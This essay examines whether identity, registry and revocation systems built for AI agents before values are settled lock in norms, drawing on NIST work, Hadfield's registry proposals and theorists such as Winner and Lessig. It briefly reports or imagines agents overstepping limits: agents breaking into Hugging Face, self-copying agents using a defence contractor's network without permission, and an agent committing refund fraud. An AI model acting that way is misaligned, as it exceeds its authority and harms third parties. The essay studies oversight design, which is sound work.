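# Whether building enforcement systems for AI agents before settling values locks in norms

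## What is being built for AI agents, and what the question asks

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts on general instructions, using tools such as browsers, accounts and payments. Companies, standards bodies and governments are building enforcement infrastructure, the shared technical and legal systems that identify, monitor and penalize these agents. They are building it while people still disagree about substantive rules, meaning rules about what agents may or may not do, rather than how rules are made and applied. Critics worry that infrastructure built now will settle some of these disagreements by default, in ways that later ethical argument or democratic decision cannot undo. Others answer that rules about agents mean little until someone can tell which agent broke them.

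### One purchase, start to finish

Suppose a person asks an AI agent to buy a kettle for under £40. The agent opens a browser, compares kettles at several shops, puts one in a basket and pays. The person is the agent's principal, which means the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cited OpenAI's Operator as an agent that could already compare and buy goods this way.

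Identification happens at the login page. Many users give the agent their own password, so the shop's server records only a visit from the customer. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this habit as common and warns that it may make it hard for businesses to tell an agent from a human. The alternative is an agent ID, a checkable identifier that ties an agent's actions to a record, usually of its principal. A registry is the body or database that issues and holds these records. The agent might sign each request cryptographically, as in Web Bot Auth, a signature scheme for automated visitors, and the shop would check the signature before taking the order. Chan and colleagues compare the arrangement to a car's number plate, which leads through a registry to a driver. The ID has to point to one running copy of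 the agent, since thousands of copies of the same model may be shopping for different people at once.

The shop records the pages the agent requested and the order it placed, the company that runs the agent may record its steps, and the card network records the payment. None of them has a complete record, but if they all logged the same agent ID, an investigator or anyone else with access could join the records into a single history of what the agent did.

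The same parties can cut the agent off. The shop can refuse its next request, the bank can decline the payment, and the agent's provider can suspend the account. Each of these acts ends one relationship. Revocation means withdrawing an agent's credential or registration so that others refuse to deal with it. It affects the agent's dealings with every shop that consults the registry, so it has more effect as more shops check.

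Chan and colleagues use a wider term, agent infrastructure, for "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that shape how agents deal with the world. They contrast it with changes to the agent itself, such as training. In road safety, driver training would correspond to changing the agent, while traffic lights and speed cameras would correspond to infrastructure. They give agent infrastructure three functions:

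- Attribution ties actions and properties to an agent, its user or another party.
- Interaction covers the terms on which agents deal with others. Examples are separate channels for agent traffic, oversight layers through which a user can step in, and protocols for agents to communicate.
- Response means detecting and remedying harm, for instance through incident reports or a rollback that cancels the kettle order.

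Enforcement infrastructure is narrower than this. A protocol that lets two agents negotiate a delivery date, for instance, enforces nothing. Identity corresponds closely to attribution, and monitoring draws on oversight layers and incident reports, but sanctions have no heading of their own in the scheme. Revocation, for example, appears under certification, a branch of attribution in which some party makes, verifies and withdraws claims about an agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that such a system could warn others away from agents that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites without HTTPS. They reason that restricting whom an agent can deal with restricts the harm it can do. That reasoning is sound whatever the grounds for exclusion, so a registry that can shut out agents without safeguards can also shut out agents that compete with its owner or serve an unpopular cause.

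### What exists in late 2026

The main American plan is *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper that NIST's cybersecurity centre opened for comment from February to April. It lists five areas of interest: identifying agents as distinct from humans, authorising what they do, delegating a user's access to them, logging their actions, and tracking the data that feeds their decisions. Most of the components are existing standards. OAuth 2.0, used in "log in with" buttons, would supply the tokens a server checks to determine what an agent may access. SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and SCIM is used to create, update and revoke identities across many systems at once.

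Much of the paper consists of open questions, including whether an agent's identity should be fixed or expire with the task, how to revoke an agent's keys or bind its identity to a human's, and how an agent can log its actions and intent in a tamper-proof record. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports over 600 formal responses. The planned end product is a voluntary practice guide with worked examples.

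This first effort does not cover the kettle purchase. Booth and colleagues limit the effort to enterprise uses, where an organisation has more control over both the agents and the systems they reach. They leave external agents from untrusted sources, which are the kind shops face, for possible later work. NIST concedes that businesses have little or no control over the identity of a consumer's agent, and reports that work at the standards body FIDO on credentials binding agents to their users is still at an early stage. NIST thinks people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

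In August NIST promised to set out principles for "durable agentic design", and on 27 October it published a further post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Security engineers value durability because they have watched weak identity systems fail for decades. But durability also makes the choices inside a system harder to change, which is the problem for anyone who doubts those choices.

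Governments differ in how far they have gone in developing identity systems for agents. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). In a 2026 guide, the Cyberspace Administration of China called for a central registration platform that would hold an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certification. A Chinese standards committee has also begun drafting a national identity code for agents.

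Protocols have spread faster than any of these official schemes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines how an agent finds and uses outside tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) defines how one agent asks another to do work. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports over 110 million downloads a month for MCP and more than 150 supporting organisations for A2A, which reached version 1.0 in April 2026. Downloads are a loose measure, since one developer's machines can fetch the same package many times, but the largest cloud companies now back both protocols. The paper also reports that one registry, the Almanac on the agent platform Agentverse, had over 36,000 agents by early 2026. The large cloud providers run their own proprietary identity systems, and nobody has settled whether an agent created on one platform can prove its identity and reputation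 on another.

Neither MCP nor A2A is an enforcement system. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, observe that MCP makes it easy to standardise what a tool offers but leaves open whether a given use is authorised or safe. A2A lets agents cooperate without revealing their plans, tools or prompts, which protects their owners' methods but makes it harder to assign liability when something goes wrong. Xiong and colleagues treat the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body formed to keep agent standards from splitting along company lines, as more important. Bringing protocols under a neutral body early gives them a settled process for new versions and other changes, which directly affects whether anyone can revise them later.

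Agreement has gone furthest on attribution, increasingly through credentials made specifically for agents. Even there, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) treats delegated authority and access control at large scale as long-term questions for highly autonomous agents. Tools for detecting and remedying harm are less mature, and most runtime monitoring still happens inside individual companies' systems. Compliance is also uneven, and some popular agents ignore robots.txt, the file in which a website states which automated visitors it will accept. Agents are not locked into a norm they can ignore without penalty. Pressure to fix this could change that, because the obvious remedy is for shops and platforms to refuse any agent that does not identify itself.

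### Three claims inside one question

The question of whether enforcement infrastructure locks in norms involves three claims. Each needs different evidence, and an argument for one can easily be mistaken for an argument for all three.

One claim is that infrastructure contains value choices, such as how to bind an agent to a legal identity. Chan and colleagues stress that linking an agent to a person does not require publishing the person's name. When an agent buys something, the system could show the shop who the buyer is, let only authorised parties open the record (in a legal action, say), or reveal only that some real person is responsible. These designs balance privacy and accountability differently, and engineering facts alone can't determine which is best. Many other design decisions, such as whether the date comes before the serial number in a registry entry, don't affect anyone's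 rights. As a rough test, a decision involves values if informed people who agreed about all the technical facts would still have reason to object to it.

To say that the choices persist is a further claim. Three terms from economics and the history of technology help explain it. Path dependence means that early events, even small ones, affect later outcomes. A switching cost is everything someone must spend or lose to move from one system to another. Lock-in means that a choice persists because the switching cost is too high, even for those who would now choose otherwise. Suppose the kettle shop picked its registry because that registry's salesman happened to call first. The choice is path dependent, but the shop is not locked in if it can change registries in an afternoon. Now suppose the shop has written its checkout around the registry's ID format, trained its fraud team on the registry's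 records, and come to rely on customers whose agents carry no other ID. The switching cost then includes rewriting the checkout, retraining the team, and losing sales to those customers.

Some parts of the infrastructure will probably be harder to replace than others. Chan and colleagues point out that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas oversight layers and rollbacks help with malfunctioning agents even when few organisations adopt them. A company can replace its own rollback tool without asking anyone, but a shop that abandons a widely used ID has to persuade agents, payment firms and other shops to switch too, or go without their business. Lock-in, if it occurs, is therefore most likely in identity and revocation, and builders have made the most progress on identity.

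The hardest claim to establish is that value choices persist against people's later considered judgment. Persistence alone is not a problem. A rule that a defrauded shop must be able to find someone answerable for the agent might last fifty years because people keep approving of it, as they do of number plates. Persistence becomes a problem when people have deliberated, decided through a legitimate procedure that they want something else, and found that they cannot have it without intolerable expense or disruption. This is hard to observe. Few systems are impossible to replace, so the claim is a matter of degree. People also grow used to what they have, and their later approval may be a product of the system they are judging.

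Norms are locked in only if all three claims hold. Suppose every agent ID comes to disclose its principal's name to every shop. Ten years later, after long debate, a legislature decides that people should be able to buy lawful goods through agents without naming themselves. Shops reply that their checkouts, fraud checks and insurance contracts depend on the name, and the legislature grants exemptions until the law has little effect. The value choice built into the IDs then persists even though the legislature has rejected it. It would not be locked in if the legislature had kept the naming rule because it still thought the rule wise, or if the shops had updated their software within a year.

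### Deciding early or deciding late

This difficulty of timing is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it cheaply, but they don't know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is part of industry and daily life, and changing it is expensive and slow. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the first decade of the twentieth century, which considered dust from untarred roads the motor car's most serious problem.

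Different parts of agent infrastructure are at different points along this curve. Standards for consumers' agents are at an early stage, so changing direction would be easy, but nobody has seen how a market behaves when agents do much of the buying. MCP already has an installed base, so it is further along. The dilemma does not by itself favour either waiting or haste. If standards bodies waited until they knew more, password sharing and proprietary identity systems would keep spreading, and those carry value choices that no public body has examined. But an early design rests on guesses about which harms will matter. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can later correct.

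There are three main positions on the problem. Some would build first, arguing that rules of any kind depend on being able to find whoever is responsible for an agent. They include the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of Chan's, who has proposed registering agents. Others would limit enforcement power until people agree on the rules it should serve, since otherwise whoever can exclude agents will set those rules. A third group would build now but design for revisability, which means how cheaply, quickly and safely people can change a system's built-in rules, and who can change them.

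## The case for building first

The case for building first rests on the distinction between substantive rules and the courts, registries and procedures for making and applying them. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) calls these institutions and procedures legal infrastructure and argues that debates about AI have largely overlooked them. US state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills by mid-2025, but when she wrote, no American government kept a registry specifically for AI.

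Hadfield proposes a registry for the most advanced AI models, another for AI agents, and a market in licensed private regulators. The model registry would give governments information about those models, and the agent registry would help courts find whoever is responsible for an agent's actions.

### From identification to rules

To start a lawsuit, a claimant has to name a defendant, show that the court has authority over that defendant, and deliver papers to an address. Companies register an address and a person authorised to receive the papers, so a customer can sue a retailer without tracking down its shareholders. AI agents have no such registration. Hadfield borrows a test from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who imagined telling an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. Such an agent might sign supply contracts, hire people and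 set prices. If it failed to pay a supplier, the supplier might have no way to find out which user to sue. In mid-2025, agents still needed a user to enter a name and card number for each purchase, but developers are working to remove that step.

Regulators have a similar difficulty with AI models, since they know mostly what the companies choose to tell them. An agency can buy a car and crash it to find out whether it is safe, but outside researchers cannot rebuild a leading model, because training one costs tens of millions of dollars and companies keep their methods secret. There is also no established science for predicting what abilities a larger model will have.

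Hadfield then argues that a registry could supply this information without setting any standard of conduct, just as a company can register without proving that it is well run. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly first proposed the idea in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023). They wanted developers to describe their models to the government without having to pass any test. They set the threshold just above GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Hadfield explains that they had no particular evidence of danger at that level, but chose it because governments knew least about models beyond it.

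A legislature that wanted to restrict models capable of helping to design a pathogen would first need records of which models exist, who runs them and what their developers have found in testing. Scientists disagree about whether such restrictions are necessary. Of the three who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton believe AI threatens human survival, while Yann LeCun thinks that fear is ridiculous. A government could open a registry to collect these records before deciding who is right, and the records might help it decide.

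Hadfield argues that disagreement, the usual reason for waiting, is a reason to build. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, defends a related policy of "radical optionality", in which governments prepare for several possible futures without significantly impeding technical progress. The argument for building first is stronger for systems that gather information, which people on both sides of the dispute can use, than for systems that impose sanctions. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous has little to fear from a disclosure requirement, but may reasonably object if it comes with a power to shut models down.

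### How a registry could switch off a model

Under Hadfield's plan, a developer would disclose a model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, the tests the developer had run, and what it knew of the model's capabilities and risks. Only the government would see this information, much as only the tax authority sees a tax return. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a report Hadfield co-wrote, adds that developers would check their entries twice a year and that those who failed to comply would pay a percentage of their annual turnover.

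Customers would do most of the enforcement. Employers must already check that a new hire is allowed to work in the country, and banks must check that a business is registered before opening an account for it. Hadfield would similarly require commercial buyers of AI to check for registration, and penalize those who didn't. Developers would then have to register to sell, and the rule would apply to foreign companies without officials having to pursue them abroad.

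This duty turns the registry into an off-switch. Suppose a hospital's scheduling software sends requests to a model over the internet and checks the model's registration before each request. A rival developer tells the registry it has found a dangerous capability in its own model. Officials suspect the hospital's model has it too, so they suspend that model's registration. The next check fails, and the hospital stops using the model, as does every other customer that obeys the law. Hadfield notes that this requires a technical system for continuous checking. She leaves open whether a business should have to check a model it has downloaded and runs on its own machines.

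The same mechanism would apply to agents. A shop would verify an agent's registration before taking its order, and an agent that broke the rules would lose its registration and therefore most of its economic value. Revocation would be powerful because the law would require shops to check the registry, so every law-abiding shop would refuse a revoked agent at once, not just the shops that chose to check.

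### What the registry leaves to later law

Hadfield does not say who should pay when an agent causes harm. A legislature could make either the user or the developer of the underlying model strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. In either case, the registry would have to link each agent to an accountable person or company.

The legislature could also make agents legal persons, able to own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Hadfield sees a reasonable chance of this happening, for the same reasons that corporations became legal persons. Tracing every transaction back to an individual is expensive, and holding one person responsible for another's unforeseeable acts can be unfair. The registry would then have to record the agent's own assets and obligations, and the agent would need money or insurance to meet claims.

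Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report that Argentina's Congress is already considering a bill from President Javier Milei to give AI agents a form of personhood, and that Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July. They are more cautious than the other 2026 paper. They write that existing law on negligence, property and corporations may be enough, and that personhood could let people escape liability by shifting it to an agent.

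Hadfield's remaining proposal, the regulatory market, addresses a shortage of expertise. She developed it with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A government would set an outcome, for example that self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers. It would then license several private firms to work out the technical requirements, and every AI company would have to sign up with one of them. Competing for customers might tempt the firms to be lenient, but a firm that failed to deliver the outcome would lose its licence and its whole business. Hadfield accepts that everything depends on how well the government supervises these firms. The technical requirements would be easy to revise because a firm could change them without new legislation. But the government has to choose an outcome before the market can start, so the market cannot come before agreement on values, whereas a registry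 might.

### An agent ID that hides its principal

The most detailed design for an agent registry came out of a workshop that Hadfield hosted in August 2026 with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. About 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators attended. They met soon after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators eventually traced that attack to OpenAI. Hadfield and colleagues worry that investigators could not trace a more careful attacker, or an agent with no principal.

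Their design gives each agent a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. To get one, the agent must register with a third-party registry that ties it to a legal person. The identifier is pseudonymous because it does not reveal who that person is. In identity engineering, "pairwise" means that each counterparty receives a different identifier, so two shops cannot compare their logs to discover that they served the same agent.

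The registry also holds an agent profile. Its standard entries would be the principal's identity, the scope of the agent's authority and who granted it, and a "bill of materials" naming the model, its provider and the evaluations it has been through. Other fields would vary by industry. A counterparty could ignore identity, confirm only that an identifier exists, or ask for particular parts of the profile, with the agent's permission. The proposal includes stricter requirements for riskier acts, such as opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials. A neutral third party would hold sensitive data in escrow and release it only through due process of law after an agent has caused harm.

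Suppose an agent registered in this way orders 60 kettles at £35 each, then obtains refunds with forged return receipts. The shop loses £2,100. At the time of sale, it confirmed that the agent's identifier was genuine and asked for nothing more, so its records contain the identifier, the orders and the false receipts. The shop sends these to the registry, which matches the identifier to an agent. If the agent's permissions allow, the registry may also tell the shop what the agent was authorised to do. A spending limit of £40 would suggest that the agent exceeded its instructions, but would not prove the principal innocent.

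The principal's name is in escrow, so the shop applies to a court. The judge looks at the evidence and orders the escrow holder to release the principal's name and address, but not a list of the agent's other purchases. The shop can now serve papers on the principal. Whether the principal has to pay depends on liability law, which the design does not change.

The paper leaves open how strong the shop's evidence must be, whether the police would also need a court order, and which country's law applies when the registry is abroad. A court application might cost more than £2,100. If a fraudster had registered with a stolen passport, the registry would lead the shop to another victim. The design also protects people from curious shops by letting only the registry connect an agent's identifiers. Concentrating that knowledge in one place may well be worthwhile, but it is a value choice.

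### How neutral the registry is

Hadfield describes the laws she wants as "constitutive and process-based rather than substantive", but parts of her own account make that description hard to accept in full.

Hadfield borrows the idea of legibility, meaning how far a state can see and record what it governs, from the political scientist James Scott. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott argued that rulers made societies legible to simplify taxation, conscription and the prevention of rebellion. Surveyors reduced complicated local land customs to maps that an outsider could read, and officials imposed permanent surnames to tell people apart in their records. Hadfield repeats some of this history, noting that the Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames from the fourth century BCE and that colonial powers later did the same to make their subjects easier to administer. Scott adds that people often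 resisted registration because they feared, with good reason, that new taxes or conscription would follow.

These registries recorded what a tax collector or recruiting officer needed to know. Somebody would also have to choose the fields for any agent registry. The August profile names the principal and the model's provider, which suits a law that makes either liable. It has no standard field for an agent's own assets or insurance, which legal personhood would require. This bias is slight, because the operators could add a field later.

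A duty to register is harder to describe as neutral. The 2023 proposal would have made it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, which limits what people may do. Someone who thinks individuals should be free to run software without telling the state would object, however light the paperwork.

The most serious doubt concerns the off-switch, Hadfield's proposal to let officials suspend a registration when they detect "significant enough risks". Somebody would have to decide how much risk is enough, and Bengio and LeCun would give very different answers. Officials who suspended a model for a false disclosure would be enforcing the registration rule, but if they suspended it for a dangerous capability, they would be applying a substantive standard that no legislature had set. Hadfield says little about who would make this decision, what evidence they would need or how a developer could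 appeal.

McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and would exclude licensing from it. They also list licensing, tiered access to models and mandatory on-off switches among the policies it could later support, but they want such measures only if evidence shows a need. Still, a registry makes restrictions easier to impose, and a government may not share its designers' aims. McKernon and colleagues describe China's algorithm registry as designed mainly to manage effects on public opinion and prevent social disruption.

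A New York law will partly test Hadfield's proposal. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of state law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement disclosing their names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Developers that don't file face a penalty of $1,000 a day, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. The law does less than Hadfield asked for, because it registers companies rather than models or agents, requires no information about capabilities and doesn't require buyers to check registration.

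Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that the registering office will also receive incident reports and quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk, and that the governor said the state could look into an AI "kill switch". So far this is weak evidence that the registry is accumulating powers, as a critic might argue. Legislators chose the reporting duties openly, in the same legislation as the registry, and California's governor and members of Congress have proposed kill switches as well.

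### The best reply

Even Scott's argument offers Hadfield some support. Scott thought the worst state-planned disasters required four conditions together: the administrative ordering of society, an ideology of sweeping scientific improvement, an authoritarian state, and a civil society too weak to resist. He considered the administrative tools unremarkable on their own, and as vital to welfare and freedom as to a despot's plans. Surnames, for example, once helped armies find conscripts and now help people vote and collect pensions. On this view, courts, elections and a free press protect against abuse much better than withholding information from the state does.

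Her more important reply is that public enforcement should be compared with the private power that delay would leave in place, which has few legal limits. AI companies already know a great deal about their models and agents, and can cut off customers under terms those customers never negotiated. In 2023 Hadfield and colleagues wrote that it was "not democratically legitimate" for companies alone to have this knowledge. A public registry would share it with officials whom courts can overrule and voters can remove.

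This is a good reason to have a public registry, but the registry would not be neutral, because it restricts anonymity from the start. It supports the narrower claim that registration is compatible with many later rules about liability and conduct. Hadfield could defend that claim more easily if the founding law let officials suspend a registration only for failing to register or for lying, until a legislature added other grounds. But officials would then lose the ability to respond quickly to a newly discovered danger, which is one of the main attractions of her off-switch.

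The August design creates a further difficulty for this reply. In her 2026 paper, Hadfield argues that private registries can govern only their own members and the parties to a transaction, and that protecting third parties requires public registration. A person defamed by an agent, for instance, has no contract with the agent or its registry. The August proposal says that its system needs no new law or government body and could begin with companies adopting existing standards. A court could still order a private registry to open its records, but nothing would require a dangerous agent to join one. Starting this way would be quicker, but it would leave private operators to write the first rules on who may register and who may be excluded, the power that Hadfield wanted to bring under democratic control.

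## The case that enforcement tools settle norms before anyone debates them

An agent registry's first rules would mostly be database fields, default settings and conditions in software. Engineers trying to get a system working by a deadline might choose them. Critics who want rules agreed before anyone gains the power to enforce them argue that such choices govern people much as laws do, and take effect before the public debate a law would normally get.

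### Low bridges and computer code

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) gives the best-known version of this argument. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, wrote that the design of a device can settle a dispute in a community, as a vote or a statute can. His most famous example was the parkways built on Long Island by Robert Moses, who directed New York's public works for decades. Some of the overpasses left as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for twelve-foot buses. Following Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses had ordered low bridges to keep out poor and black New Yorkers, who usually travelled by bus. One result was to limit their access to Jones Beach, a public park.

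In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed most of this story. The evidence for Moses's intentions came from two interviews that Caro conducted decades after the bridges were built. American parkways generally banned buses and lorries, so Moses was following normal practice. Other roads led to the beaches too.

Later evidence partly supports Caro. The historian Thomas Campanella measured the bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway and on three comparable parkways nearby. Braverman (2017) reports in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* that clearances on Moses's road averaged 2.73 metres eastbound, against 2.94, 3.08 and 3.13 metres on the others. The bridges were unusually low, but their height doesn't prove why they were built that way. An article from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, cites a 1937 timetable of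 daily buses from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach.

The example therefore shows less than Winner thought. While the ban on buses lasted, the low bridges excluded no additional people. If officials had lifted the ban, tall buses still couldn't have used the road until somebody rebuilt the bridges. A physical design can keep a rule in effect after its repeal, whatever the designer intended.

Winner gave other examples that don't depend on anyone's motives. Buses, buildings and pavements kept many disabled people out of public life, mainly because designers had neglected their needs. The mechanical tomato harvester, developed at the University of California, cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost over $50,000, which only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late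 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two researchers who studied the controversy found no sign that the developers had wanted to concentrate the industry. Like Collingridge, Winner concluded that people have by far the most freedom of choice when they first introduce a technology.

In a reply to critics, *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), Joerges also doubted that the general claim holds for any technical object. He thought power lies in people's rights to control and use a thing, and only rarely in its shape. This is a good objection to arguments about concrete structures, but it has less force against enforcement software, because a list of who may enter, who may exclude others and who may edit the list is itself a set of control rights.

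Joel Reidenberg, a law professor, argued in *Lex Informatica* (1997) that technical capabilities and design choices impose rules on a computer network's users, and that policymakers should learn to recognise and encourage such rules. In *The Laws of Cyberspace* (1998), Lawrence Lessig listed four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the way the physical or digital world is built. Law punishes people after they act, whereas architecture can stop them from acting.

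This difference affects how people come to debate a rule. Suppose the law requires shops to refuse unregistered agents. A shopkeeper who thinks the law unjust can serve one anyway and, if prosecuted, challenge the law in court. If the checkout software rejects unregistered agents automatically and the shopkeeper can't change it, nobody commits an offence, so no prosecutor has to decide whether to bring a case and no judge hears one. Lessig's book *Code* (1999) makes a similar argument, which Grimmelmann (2005) summarises as saying that decisions about the internet's technical future will have the force of law while defying many of our assumptions about law.

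The lawyer Lee Tien goes further, claiming that a government that regulates through architecture may distort the norms themselves, because people often work out norms such as privacy by living with a new technology and arguing about it. Shoppers who had only ever used agents that disclosed their names might not see disclosure as a loss. This is the strongest form of the critics' case, but also the hardest to test, because nobody can observe what those shoppers would otherwise have believed.

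Enforcement infrastructure can carry values through the categories it uses, the facts it records, the sanctions it allows, and the rights people have to operate or amend it.

### What counts as one agent

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI agent, Claude, speed up the home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, FBI officers explain that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will claim the one that authorised part of the plan. The authors ask how many AI actors the story contains. The eighteen Claudes might count as one, since they began as identical copies, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory.

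Simpler versions of this arrangement already exist. Srinivasan (2026) describes systems in which a main agent divides a request among specialist agents, often built by different companies. She argues that the liability frameworks now being written still assume a single agent.

A registry's designers can't leave the question open, because revocation has to apply to something. Take the agent that ordered 60 kettles and forged the return receipts. Suppose it was one of seventeen copies working for the same principal, and three of them took part in the fraud, but the shop caught only one. The designers could choose among several units:

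- If each running copy is a separate agent, revocation stops the copy that the shop caught. The other two carry on, and the principal can start a replacement.
- If all of a principal's copies count as one agent, revocation stops the fraud. It also stops fourteen copies that did nothing wrong, including perhaps one that was ordering the principal's medicine.
- If the unit is the model, thousands of strangers lose their shopping agents because of one customer's fraud.

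The choice of which unit gets an ID determines who is punished. Chan and colleagues prefer an ID for each running copy of an agent, which protects strangers but makes it easier for a dishonest principal to continue. Whether it is worse to punish strangers or to let that principal continue is a value choice.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which ties an AI's action to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals so that the law can give each unit a reason to behave. If a penalty falls on the wrong AI, the one that caused the harm has no reason to change.

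Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It would be a legal person and act only through a secure digital certificate. The law would not have to specify in advance which AIs belong together. The AIs in charge would need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would share control only with AIs whose goals matched theirs. Companies that chose badly would run out of resources. They expect that each surviving A-corp would eventually behave like a single agent and respond to fines as a firm does. This avoids an arbitrary definition, but it depends on a prediction about how AIs will organise themselves, and many people could suffer harm while the badly run companies failed.

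### Who can be a principal

Under the same proposal, every A-corp must have identifiable human owners. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) adds that founders would have to disclose who ultimately owns the company and changes of ownership would go on a public record. These requirements have the same aim as Hadfield's registry.

A mandatory human-owner field would also settle the much larger question of whether an agent can have legal rights without an owner. Suppose a legislature later decides that some ownerless agents should be able to hold property or bring claims on their own behalf. Such an agent could not complete the registration form, so it could not get a certificate, which it would need to make a contract. Until somebody rebuilt the registry, its software would keep rejecting agents that the legislature had decided to recognise.

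Arbel and colleagues do not deny that agents might deserve such standing. They say their argument is practical and doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious, and that consciousness would be an additional reason to treat AIs as legal persons. But the ownership rule settles part of the question they leave open.

Small differences in how the owner field is worded matter. The design from Hadfield's August workshop ties each identifier to a "legal person", a category that a legislature could extend to agents. If it did, a field that accepts only human owners would have to be rebuilt. Making the field optional would not be neutral either. According to *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI* (Pearson, 2026), Argentina's president proposes a form of personhood called a "non-human corporation", in which human shareholders are optional. That leaves room for independent agents, but it also raises the danger,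 noted by Hadfield and colleagues, that people will shift their liability to an agent.

If a principal field pairs every agent in a registry with a human, judges may find it natural to treat the agent's actions as that person's own. Writers at LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, warn that mapping AI actions onto human ones can hide significant differences between them. They prefer legal categories that let courts reason about AI systems in their own right.

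### What the system can record

Suppose a registry counts complaints against each agent but has no field for the principal's reply. One agent has 40 complaints, 38 of them from a single competitor. Shops that refuse any agent with more than 30 complaints will turn it away. Because a programmer left out a field and the shops' software uses the total to measure honesty, accused principals have no right to answer, even though nobody decided this.

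Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, looked for omissions in the specifications of five protocols that agents use to communicate, find tools or establish trust. They asked whether the protocols could support groups of agents that make decisions together under rules. They used six dimensions:

- Membership covers admitting and removing participants and giving them roles.
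- Deliberation is structured argument, with challenges and responses.
- Voting combines the participants' preferences into a decision.
- Dissent preservation keeps minority views in the record of the decision.
- Human escalation sends a decision to a person under defined conditions.
- Audit means a tamper-evident log from which someone could reconstruct the decision.

Each protocol scored two points for every dimension it fully supported, one for partial support and none if the feature was absent, so the maximum across the six dimensions was 12. No protocol fully supported any dimension.

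| Protocol | Main purpose | Partly supported | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Giving agents access to tools and data | Audit | 1 |
| A2A | Delegating tasks to other agents | Membership | 1 |
| ACP | Structured messages and negotiation | Membership, deliberation | 2 |
| ANP | Routing messages between agents | None | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | Identity and reputation records on a blockchain | Membership, audit | 2 |

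None of the five protocols included voting, dissent preservation or human escalation. In Kang and Diponegoro's example, five agents decide whether a proposed computer system meets compliance requirements, and the security agent objects that there is too little evidence. The protocols could carry this objection as ordinary message content, but none has a standard way to mark it as dissent and attach it to the final decision. An auditor who relied on the standard fields might see only that the group had approved the system.

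The absence of human escalation matters most for enforcement. MCP lets a tool ask a user for input during a task, but Kang and Diponegoro don't count this as escalation because the protocol has no rule that sends a decision to a human when the risk is high or the agents' confidence is low. A company that wants a person to review every revocation has to write that rule itself.

The low scores depend partly on what Kang and Diponegoro chose to measure. They acknowledge that their six dimensions draw on Western ideas about organisations, including the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's work on public argument and the American meeting manual *Robert's Rules of Order*. They also had to judge what deserved partial credit. Most of the protocols were designed for narrower jobs, and a system for connecting agents to tools is hardly defective because it lacks a voting procedure. Someone mainly concerned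 with fair punishment would have chosen other dimensions, such as notice of an accusation and a right of appeal. Kang and Diponegoro treat norm enforcement as part of deliberation and voting, so they don't score it separately.

Developers can also build a function on top of a protocol that lacks it. A bank could use A2A to pass tasks between agents and still require a manager's approval in its own software. The study therefore doesn't show that these protocols stop people from governing agents well. It does show that developers get a shared method for delegating tasks by default but must design human review themselves, and some of them probably won't.

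### Which sanctions it can apply

A court can't fine an agent that has no money, or freeze one it can't locate. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner's death. When it causes harm, there is no owner to sue.

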